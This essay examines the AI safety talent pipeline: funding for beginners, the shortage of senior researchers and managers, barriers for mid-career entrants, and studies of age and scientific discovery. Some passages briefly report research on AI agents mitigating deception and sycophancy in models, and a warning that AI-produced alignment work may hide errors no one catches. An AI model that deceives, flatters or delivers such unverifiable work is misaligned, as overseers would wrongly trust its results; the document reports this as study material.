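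This objection is a good reason to choose recipients carefully but a much weaker reason to fund nobody. A short paid test could identify promising applicants, and funders could then ask which of them need money. If a tenth of the 2,200 passed and a third of those needed help, about 73 people would qualify. At $3,000 each, the grants would cost roughly $220,000, less than half the cost of MATS's latest rise for a cohort of 120. Some people would exaggerate their need, but the grants are small enough that funders could accept a few mistakes. One free day a week would raise Clare's research time from about 10 hours to 18 without her having to give up her job.

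## The shortage of senior researchers

Funding can give more beginners the time to compete for a place, but they then need supervisors. Many employers in AI safety struggle to find senior researchers, meaning people who can set a research agenda and supervise others. The fullest account of the reasons comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. Teichman calls the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The report updates MATS's earlier *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, which drew on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024.

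### How the shortage sustains itself

A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well. Once an organisation's senior staff reach that limit, more money doesn't help it train more people, so it looks for recruits who need little supervision. It also hires more cautiously, because a recruit who needs constant help takes time from everyone else. This is why a reference from a trusted colleague counts for so much. Juniors who need a year or two of guidance don't get hired, so they never become the senior researchers these organisations will want later.

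Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, so it employs 12 juniors. Each year, a tenth of the juniors become able to supervise others and 5 percent of the seniors leave, so on average the organisation gains 1.2 seniors and loses 0.2. After a year it has five seniors and room for 15 juniors, so its staff can grow from 16 to 20, or by 25 percent. However much money it has, it can't grow faster without overloading its seniors or hiring more from elsewhere.

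In general, if each senior supervises k juniors, a share r of the juniors become supervisors each year and a share d of the seniors leave, the number of seniors grows each year by

g = kr − d

| Juniors per senior (k) | Juniors who become supervisors each year (r) | Yearly growth in seniors (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −5% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

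An organisation growing 25 percent a year doubles in just over three years, about as fast as the technical workforce seems to have grown between 2022 and 2025. This match means little because the rates are guesses. Comparing the rows is more useful. If a senior takes on five juniors instead of three and they learn half as fast as a result, the supply of seniors grows more slowly, even though more people are in training.

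The top row describes an organisation that hires no juniors. It can grow by recruiting seniors from other organisations, but if no organisation hired juniors, the total would shrink by 5 percent a year. Each organisation still has a reason to hire only seniors, because training a junior takes a senior's time and the junior may then leave for a better-paid job. Fellowships partly solve this problem, since donors pay for the training and any employer can hire the fellows. Recruiting experienced people from other professions, which the model omits, would also help.

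Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's interviews had enough people to supervise new staff but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

Even organisations that want only independent researchers have trouble recognising them. Some interviewees told MATS that a three-month fellowship is too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted work trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Nobody seems to have tested whether four weeks is long enough to tell the difference.

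### What job advertisements show

At first sight, job openings fit the interviewees' account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6 percent, or about four roles, were open to early-career applicants, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46 percent had an explicitly senior title. Eleven roles stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. The early-career share on Anthropic's job board was nearly the same, though most jobs there are unrelated to safety.

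The senior titles include Chief of Staff and Director, so many of these posts may be for managers rather than researchers. Nearly half of the roles are neither senior nor junior, and a strong junior candidate might get some of them. The sample also covers only organisations whose job listings a computer can read. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that entry is probably even harder than the figures suggest, because employers fill many senior posts through contacts and never advertise them.

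A count of open posts on a single day also overrepresents posts that are hard to fill, because they stay open longer. If organisations created equal numbers of junior and senior posts, but took one month to fill a junior post and six to fill a senior one, six out of seven open posts on any given day would be senior. The count is therefore better evidence that senior people are hard to find than that organisations rarely hire juniors.

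AI safety organizations clearly do hire some junior researchers. About 80 percent of the former fellows in Clay's LinkedIn data still worked in AI safety. Teichman's interviewees also strongly preferred "Iterators", MATS's name for people who can quickly run experiments on somebody else's agenda. Iterators don't have to be senior, but they do have to work without much help. The shortage of supervisors may not be a serious obstacle for people who win a fellowship, but it matters more for the much larger number who apply and are nearly good enough.

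### Mentors, money or management

The 87 prospective MATS mentors for winter 2024–25 wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had only about 80 places. These figures, which are MATS's own, seem to contradict the idea that mentors are scarce. One reader of the figures had assumed that it was hard to persuade busy senior researchers to take part at all.

Many of the 87 may not have been good enough. MATS asked advisers to rate the mentors who applied, and generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10 and some who scored between 5 and 7. But it chose these cut-offs partly to fit the number of fellows it could take, so a mentor it rejected in a year with 80 places might have been accepted in a year with 150. By summer 2026, MATS was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, or little more than one fellow per mentor, although mentors who applied in 2024 had asked for an average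 of 2.6.

A better explanation is that mentoring a fellow takes much less commitment than employing a junior, so someone can reasonably want three fellows for a season but be unwilling to take responsibility for three permanent employees. If a fellowship lasts 12 weeks, supervising 223 fellows is equivalent to supervising about 51 juniors for a year, or 0.6 for each of the 87 mentors. The true load is higher if mentors stay involved during the funded extension. But MATS provides a research manager and pays the fellow, and a disappointed mentor can choose not to work with the fellow again.

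At the fellowship stage, MATS has been limited more by places, which cost money, than by mentors. It once cut its stipend partly so that it could admit about 18 more fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many other fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though they reject almost everyone who applies. Either very few applicants are good enough or, as Zurek suspects, rushed reviewers miss some who are.

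After the fellowship, management seems to be the tighter limit. Zurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find. They don't have to be great researchers, so an organisation could let its senior researchers supervise more people by giving some of the management work to someone else. Senior operations staff are scarce too, and Zurek argues that a good head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers.

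The shortage of money is partly due to a shortage of experienced grantmakers. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they have no time to assess them. Foundations are hiring quickly (Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year), but new grantmakers also need someone to teach them. Zurek's review relies heavily on material from MATS and Kidd, so it should not count as independent confirmation of Teichman's interviews.

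### What the field's leaders think

The February 2026 survey of 59 leaders' AGI forecasts came from the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. According to their summary, attendees broadly agreed that talent, not funding, is the main limit on AI safety. The organisers drew this conclusion from memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, not from the survey, so there is no count of how many agreed.

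One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people than to train more juniors, because experienced people can found and lead organisations and bring in other experienced people they know. The respondent also thought that most existing fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies, which they considered fine but not sufficient.

The survey suggests that some of the missing senior people are not researchers. Respondents could choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and relations between the United States and China all ranked higher. Work in these areas requires people who know how to run a campaign or negotiate with a government, skills that a machine-learning fellowship doesn't teach.

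Critics objected to the guest list. One wrote that the organisers had partly invited people who already shared views associated with effective altruism and a few offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The organisers had then, the critic wrote, asked them to read memos by prominent members of the same group. In this critic's view, the attendees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another critic named five groups with distinct views, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and an attendee replied that about half of the groups were decently represented. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably completed the survey before reading any.

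The criticism matters less for hiring than for predictions about AI, since people with different views of the risks can all have trouble filling a post. A more relevant bias is that leaders of established organisations have, almost by definition, already raised money. Someone whose project failed for lack of funding is unlikely to attend a summit for leaders or be interviewed as a hiring manager. AI Safety Camp, which had no money for stipends, would probably name a different main limit.

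### How AI changes the demand

Teichman's interviewees expect AI to make the shortage worse. They expect demand to fall within two to five years for juniors who carry out technical work, and to rise for people with research taste. They already see experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations also expect "Connectors", who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, so the interviewees' forecasting record is unknown.

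Two studies that Anthropic published in August 2026 test different parts of this prediction. The first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave teams of five AI agents the job of making small open models safer. The agents worked on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and measured how much closer the model had come to a perfect score. The agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

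For comparison, 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. A team of five agents would have cost about $130 by the time it overtook the best human idea, excluding the computing power for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

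Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The agents also had a clear score to aim for, which many safety problems lack.

However, one result from Chen and colleagues counts against what the interviewees expect. They started 30 further runs from the researchers' ideas, compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the human ideas made no difference. If AI were replacing only execution, a good starting idea from an experienced person should have helped. On problems with a reliable score, AI may reduce the need for some of the judgement that makes researchers senior, as well as the need for juniors, although people still had to choose the failures and build the tests in this experiment.

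Anthropic's other study, the TASTE test by Baig and colleagues, examined judgement where no such score exists. In 60 percent of cases, the best model, Fable 5, picked the safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. The test has only 92 pairs of proposals, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Fable 5 was therefore only just better than guessing, and most other models were not measurably better than guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs that addressed different questions.

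Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and to 77 percent after close calls were also removed. The 17-point gap therefore compares a model working alone with people who had conferred, on cases where people tend to agree. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

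Other tests suggest that the answer depends on which part of research taste they measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human experts with less than half the computing power, although with only eight tasks the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, this test measures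 only resemblance, and a proposal unlike the published work could still be good.

AI has not yet made junior staff unnecessary. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Juniors who direct AI agents well may also become more productive than earlier juniors were.

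The greater danger is that AI could reduce the supply of future senior researchers. A senior researcher who gives routine experiments to AI agents gets the results without training anyone. In the hypothetical organisation, going from three juniors per senior to one would cut growth in the number of seniors from 25 percent a year to 5 percent. But AI could also let each senior guide more people, by answering technical questions that juniors now take to their supervisors. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

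Checking the agents' work will also take up senior researchers' time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to verify, so AI could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. An organisation would then believe that a model was safe when it was not. People who have never run an experiment are probably even less likely than experienced researchers to catch such errors. Employers therefore have a reason to keep giving juniors some experiments that an agent could do more cheaply, unless they expect AI to become good at this kind of checking before today's juniors do.

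## Experienced professionals who try to enter from other fields

Organisations that lack senior people could recruit them from other professions, and plenty of applicants seem willing. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Yet employers report that they can't find the experienced staff they need, and some leave posts open for months.

Two people trying to move into AI safety, one from business operations and the other from technology leadership, studied this puzzle in 2026. After a small first round of conversations with organisations, they held 25 more interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals seriously trying to enter the field, and seven were with organisation leaders and people who match candidates with jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, government, law and consulting.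 Thirteen people called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

Most of the 18 came to the interviewers through an earlier article, which argued that the route into the field was unreliable for people like them. Someone who had found a job quickly would have had little reason to respond. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found a job from those still looking. Their study is therefore good evidence that certain obstacles exist, but its counts don't show how common they are.

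### What applicants run into

Some employers screen for familiarity with the AI safety community. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested which events and programmes a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. A newcomer who cares a great deal about the risks from AI can still fail such a test. Nine candidates did not know which signals employers were looking for. One matchmaker described being asked to screen people for "taste, judgment, and unique online presence", none of which had a shared definition.

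This knowledge is hard to pick up from a distance. An editor who turned to AI safety after 15 years in Russian-language media observed that an online conference ticket gives access to the talks but not to the conversations where people hear about projects and jobs.

Experience in other fields can count against people. Several people told a public-health professional with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The professional replied that public health constantly requires decisions about new problems with too little information or money.

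Interviewers may have much less experience than these candidates. Eight accounts in the study describe interviewers who were still learning to assess skills outside research. Some were early in their careers, and some relied heavily on AI-written questions. Someone who has never run a finance department will struggle to tell whether a confident answer about finance is a good one. The field may therefore stay young partly because its staff find older applicants hard to judge.

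Job advertisements also cause problems. Four interviewees found that the advertisements used different terms from their own professions, so a specialist searching for work might never find the right post. Five described posts that combined several jobs because an organisation had put all its unmet needs into one listing.

Applying can also take a long time. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry. Another applicant completed weeks of forms and tests, then had a final interview with someone who was not familiar with the work.

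Fellowships, the usual way in for younger people, suit established professionals badly. Fellows have to leave their careers for about three months, often for much less pay, with no promise of a post afterwards. Finishing without an offer is worse for a 45-year-old who may have given up the job that paid the mortgage than for a 24-year-old who has lost only a summer. One sceptic of special routes for mid-career people thought that such sacrifices help show who is committed, but conceded that family obligations stop some committed people from making them. People with savings can also make these sacrifices more easily, regardless of how committed they are.

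Seven of the professionals eventually felt that carrying on was unsustainable. Five focused on building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a new organisation.

### Why employers are cautious

A bad hire can do real damage in a small team, and some of the professionals in the study described employers who would rather leave a post empty than take that risk. Applications have also become harder to trust. Recruiters described résumés that matched the advertisement too closely to be authentic, and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. Reading 670 applications takes about 56 hours, even at five minutes each.

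Experience does not guarantee good performance either. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations résumés were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while a candidate with a less obviously suitable background did very well, setting sensible priorities and showing independent judgement. This is a good reason to keep work trials, and also a reason not to reject people early for backgrounds that seem unsuitable.

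80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide, gives three reasons why employers want senior staff who already know about AI safety. Senior people make judgement calls for the whole organisation, and a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary nonprofit. People also tend to do better work, and enjoy it more, when they believe in the mission. Finally, small teams with urgent problems are reluctant to spend time on training.

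Few applicants combine knowledge of AI safety with long experience, so employers often have to choose between junior applicants who are committed to the mission and senior applicants who have little commitment to it. The second group may be smaller than it looks, because people can easily seem uncommitted before they learn the field's vocabulary. One organisation in the interviewers' first round had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A reader doubted that this happens often without much individual mentoring, and suspected that people who claim otherwise have low standards.

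The interviewees' complaint about empty posts is easier to assess with a simple model. Suppose that a good hire produces one unit of value a month until T months from now, and that a bad hire costs b units. Hiring today succeeds with probability p. Searching for another m months raises the probability to q but leaves the post empty in the meantime. Waiting is better if

(q − p)(T + b) > q · m

Suppose six more months of searching would raise the chance of a good hire from 60 to 80 percent. Waiting is then worthwhile only if T + b exceeds 24, where T is the number of months the post will matter and b is the number of months of good work a bad hire would cancel out. If the post will matter for three years and a bad hire would cancel out a year of good work, the total is 48 and waiting is better. If the employer thinks the post will matter for only one year, because AI will be dangerous by then,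 the total is 24 and waiting gains nothing. Employers who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have less reason than most to keep searching for a better candidate. The model assumes that a bad hire can't be replaced, which makes waiting look better than it is.

### Research posts and management posts

Experienced people who want to do research can at least produce work that strangers can check. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft before taking a master's degree in machine learning with a grant from Coefficient Giving. She then co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology start-up, now works at SecureBio, where he developed a test of whether AI agents can design proteins. Both are among the past recipients featured in Coefficient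 Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which highlights people who did well.

BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers most want people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk. Years of research in another field should help people lead work independently, but it is difficult to show that the experience is relevant, since selectors such as MATS mark down research in distant subjects.

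Managers have less work they can show, because their best work usually happened inside an organisation, where outsiders can't see it. 80,000 Hours describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which recruiters want proof of good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make such decisions. In separate surveys by 80,000 Hours and a grantmaker, organisations named senior management and operations posts as the hardest to fill, including chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager.

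Some of these jobs require more knowledge of AI safety than others. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, a post from spring 2026, separates "hard ops" from "soft ops". Hard ops covers finance, law and human resources, where an experienced professional can usually start without knowing about AI safety. Soft ops includes running programmes and finding talent, where the post argues that knowledge of AI safety matters more than professional expertise.

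The same post reports that advertisements for non-research jobs often draw hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements, while research advertisements draw dozens of qualified people. But the requirements include meaningful knowledge of AI safety, so someone who had run large programmes for 20 years would count as unqualified without it. One hiring manager in the interview study routinely saw at least 20 applicants a round who looked ready to advance. Much of the difference probably comes from different definitions of "qualified". The post also announced a training programme for generalists, which was a reason to stress the shortage.

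Hiring only insiders also has drawbacks. In the first round of interviews, one participant described operations teams that had no operations background and whose work needed correction. Another described researchers who had become managers out of duty and were learning to lead people as they went. Participants disagreed about whether research managers need a research background. One thought even a strong project manager would struggle without one, while another thought seniority mattered more. The participant who had done the most hiring looked for operations staff with experience at other nonprofits, which also deal with funding cycles and legal compliance.

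### Grants, searches and courses

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* lists 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000, for moves into AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants hear back in about two weeks. Recipients can't keep even a part-time job, so they still risk ending up with neither their old career nor a new one. BlueDot doesn't say how many have found work.

Coefficient Giving is also willing to fund a professor's one-year sabbatical, which is much less risky because the professor has a job to return to. Cai estimates that without his grant he would have entered the field several months later. If his case is typical, such grants mostly speed up moves that would have happened anyway, though those months matter more to people who expect advanced AI soon.

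Candidates who are recruited directly don't have to give up anything until they have an offer. 80,000 Hours draws up lists of promising people for hiring employers. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports 491 searches since 2023 and 24 known placements in which its search made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. Each search used to take two to five hours of staff time, or roughly 40 to 100 hours per known placement. Language models have since cut the time per search to as little as five minutes. These are good results for so little work, but the 24 are not all mid-career people and may not all work on AI safety.

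Courses for experienced professionals report larger numbers but use looser definitions. High Impact Professionals' *Applications open for Impact Accelerator Program* states that 79 of the 359 people (22 percent) in its first seven rounds had moved into high-impact careers. The total includes people who joined or founded global health charities, so the share who entered AI safety must be lower. High Impact Professionals estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It also removed a few earlier cases from its count because the moves never happened, which suggests that an announced career change is not reliable evidence of an actual one.

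Other programmes have reported only activity or intentions. Successif, which advises people moving into work on AI risk, has held over 400 sessions with more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals. BlueDot Impact (2025) ran a short bootcamp for operations staff, after which nine participants were strongly motivated to apply for AI safety jobs or said they would. BlueDot planned to judge the course by how many participants were working in the field about three months later, but it has not reported any hires. Some participants were still unsure what operations work in AI safety involves.

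In summer 2026, 27 people joined the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley that Kairos and Constellation set up to train generalists. The organisers hope that most residents who seek jobs will have full-time posts within a year of finishing, so it is too early to judge the programme. It was designed mainly for able juniors who have had no way to prove themselves, and it may do little for a 50-year-old manager. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the Lateral Workshop, a fully funded three-day event for experienced professionals that two residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, worked on. The workshop could help such a manager more, because three days fit into annual leave and participants can find out whether the field interests them before they risk anything.

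Some courses are for people in a single profession. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator* advertises technical AI training for mid-career nuclear policy specialists. The board also lists a seven-day BlueDot course for experienced security professionals on securing advanced AI systems. People can use this training in the jobs they already have, which avoids most of the obstacles to changing career.

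### Secondments to government

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised a post that people could take for 12 to 24 months on loan or on secondment, a temporary transfer to another employer, usually with the right to return. This would suit senior professionals who want to try the work without resigning. Nobody appears to have published how many secondees the institute has had or how many stayed in the field.

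The institute, now the AI Security Institute, has also changed how it hires. British civil service posts normally require open competition, but the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute asked for help because top AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission let it fill a small number of specialist posts for fixed periods without open competition, and raised the limit after monitoring the results. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

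The AI Security Institute has attracted senior people, though many of them already worked in AI. It reports that its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its managers have more varied backgrounds. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, served as interim director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had founded a technology start-up, became director in August 2026. Smaller organisations could hire this quickly too, but hiring without open competition also favours people the recruiters already know, and they don't know most mid-career applicants from other fields.

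## What research on age and discovery says about a young field

A shortage of experienced people would matter less if the young made most great discoveries. Many eminent scientists have thought they do. The physicist Paul Dirac, who did his Nobel-winning work at 26, wrote a verse claiming that a physicist over 30 would be better off dead. Researchers have since tested this belief by studying Nobel laureates, inventors, company founders and millions of ordinary authors. None of the studies discussed here covered AI safety, so applying their findings to alignment is inference.

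### When great scientists did their best work

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) examines the ages at which 547 Nobel laureates and 286 notable inventors did the work that made them famous. Of these achievements, 42 percent came when people were in their thirties, 30 percent in their forties and about 14 percent after 50. Only 7 percent came at 26 or younger, so Dirac was unusual even among great scientists.

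The average age also rose during the 20th century, by about eight years after allowing for changes in the mix of fields and countries. Some of this rise simply reflects an older population. To separate the two effects, Jones wrote the probability that a discovery comes from someone of age *a* as

P(a) = n(a) · x(a) / Σ n · x

Here n(a) is the share of the population aged a, x(a) is the average ability of people that age to make a great discovery, and the sum runs over all ages. Jones took n from American census records and estimated x. The ageing population accounted for about three of the eight years. The other five came from people starting later, as the average age at which they became active innovators rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000. Productivity from middle age onwards hardly changed.

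Jones argues that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, because it must also learn what the previous generation discovered. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. The two world wars provided a test. Future laureates who were between a first degree and a doctorate when war broke out finished their doctorates about two years late. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their discoveries two to three years later, although the First World War had little effect on when discoveries were made. Growing older was not enough to prepare these people for discovery, because they still had to finish their training.

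Longer training could have other causes, such as universities demanding more qualifications. Jones therefore also considered how specialised inventors were. If E is the time spent in training and b is the breadth of what a person learns, the distance to the frontier of knowledge is

D = E / b

Among ordinary American inventors, the age at first patent was rising by six years per century, and inventors were becoming less likely to switch between technical areas. Their longer training and narrower focus suggest that they had more to learn before reaching the frontier of knowledge.

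Institutions add to the delay. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites US National Institutes of Health figures showing that the average age of first-time grant recipients with PhDs rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. Scientists who can't run a laboratory until their early forties have little chance to make discoveries as laboratory heads when they are younger, however able they are.

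### The exception of quantum mechanics

Physics in the 1920s and 1930s is the best evidence for Dirac's view. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) studied 525 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine and found that the age at which they did their prizewinning work varied much more over time than between fields.

| Field | Average age at prize-winning work, before 1905 | After 1985 |
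|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

In between, physics laureates had done their prize-winning work at much younger ages. Jones and Weinberg estimate that the share who did it by 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923, while the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78 percent in 1934 and fell to 19 percent by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no similar peak.

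Theory became more important in physics, accounting for 46 percent of prize-winning work at its peak in 1933. Across the three fields, theorists made their discoveries 4.4 years earlier than experimentalists who had received their highest degree at the same age. At about the same time as theory's rise, older knowledge in physics lost some of its value. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, yet at 23 he developed one of the first complete versions of quantum mechanics. The leading physics papers of the period cited unusually recent work. Individual physicists also began to cite newer papers than they had before, so the change was not due only to younger people entering the field.

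Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have identified the causes. The fashion for theory can't fully explain the young peak, because the peak also appears when theorists and experimentalists are counted separately. Quantum mechanics supports the idea that young people do especially well when a revolution makes old training less useful, but we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

### Early peaks without better young researchers

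Ordinary scientists also tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examines whether scientists are better at research in those years. It analyses 2,887 physicists, along with scientists in other disciplines, and measures each paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

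The early peak disappeared when careers were measured in papers instead of years. A scientist's best paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Randomly swapping the citation counts among each scientist's papers, while keeping the publication dates the same, produced the same early peak as in the real careers. The peak therefore came from how many papers scientists published at each stage, not from how good the papers were.

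An example shows how this happens. An imaginary researcher publishes three papers a year for ten years, two a year for the next ten and one a year for the last ten, making 60 in all. Each paper has a 1 in 60 chance of being her best. In a second example, 100 researchers each publish two papers a year for as long as they stay in research. Half leave after ten years and the other half stay for 30.

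| Where the best paper falls | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher whose output declines | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 100 researchers, half of whom leave after ten years | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Nobody in either example gets worse at research. The second example matters because output doesn't always decline. The most successful scientists in the study almost tripled their yearly output during their careers, which makes their best paper more likely to come late. But people who have left can't publish a late paper, and their early work still counts.

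Sinatra and colleagues then built a model in which the citations of a paper, c, depend on two factors:

c = Q · p

Luck determines p, the potential of the project. Q measures how well a person turns a project into an influential paper, and it stays the same throughout a career. Both follow lognormal distributions. The variance is 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q, so luck accounts for about 82 percent of the variation in log citations between papers.

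Q still matters a lot for rare successes. With the fitted values, a scientist with a typical Q has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one paper with 200 citations in a career of 28 papers. For a scientist whose Q is one standard deviation higher, the chance is about 2.7 percent. If the first scientist wrote twice as many papers, their chance would rise only to about 1 percent. Recruiters therefore have good reason to look for people with a high Q, but the model is no reason to prefer the young, because Q doesn't change with age.

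The model is also relevant to the argument for searching very hard for exceptional people. The standard deviation of log Q is about 0.46, close to that of the mildest heavy-tailed distribution considered for elite recruitment, in which the top tenth of people produce 22 percent of the total. Q may also reflect factors other than ability, such as a famous employer or a large laboratory, which can attract citations throughout a career.

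### Lists of young geniuses

Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper. John Fenn won one for work he did late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. A list of prodigies would include Wilczek but not Fenn. It would also leave out everyone who tried something equally ambitious at 22 and failed, so it can't show a 22-year-old's chances of success.

Someone who looks only at who makes the discoveries in a young field could also easily conclude that experience doesn't help, even when it does, as Jones's formula shows. The growth model used earlier, in which technical staff double every three years, implies that only 6 percent of the AI safety workforce has ten or more years of experience. If each of these veterans were three times as likely as anyone else to make an important discovery, their weight would be 6 × 3 = 18, compared with 94 for the rest, so people with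 less than ten years of experience would still make 84 percent of the discoveries.

Survivorship also distorts studies of long careers. If the weakest researchers leave first, the average quality of those who remain can stay level even while each person declines. These departures can also make late success look rarer than it would be if everyone stayed. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026), for example, reports on people who had published for at least 25 years, which excludes a slow starter who failed to get a permanent post after ten. The study also measured how much people published, and a scientist with few papers can still make an important discovery.

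Famous company founders give a similarly misleading picture. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda used American administrative records to study founders in general. The founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies were 45 on average when they started, and earlier experience in the same industry made success much more likely. AI safety organisations are different because most are nonprofits and few people could have had long experience in such a new field. Young founders can succeed there, as Marius Hobbhahn did, who was a doctoral student in 2022 and now runs Apollo Research. But a manager who has already hired staff, raised money and closed a failing project probably has an advantage in AI safety too.

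### Whether senior scientists hold a field back

Max Planck, who originated quantum theory, thought that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

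After an eminent scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield. According to the working-paper version, the number of papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 percent on average. These papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Most of the new leaders came from other fields and drew on different literature. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used grants or journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure.

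This is good evidence that one dominant person can discourage new approaches, but much weaker evidence about age, because the newcomers were outsiders and not necessarily young. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. They warn against applying their own results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

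Studies of citations provide more direct evidence against older scientists. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) followed about 1.1 million researchers with long careers. The average age of the papers they cited rose from eight years to twelve over 40 years of publishing. Fields with more senior scientists also took up new topics more slowly. Fields usually aged before they slowed, which suggests that ageing may be a cause, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish this. A field running out of good problems might attract fewer young people.

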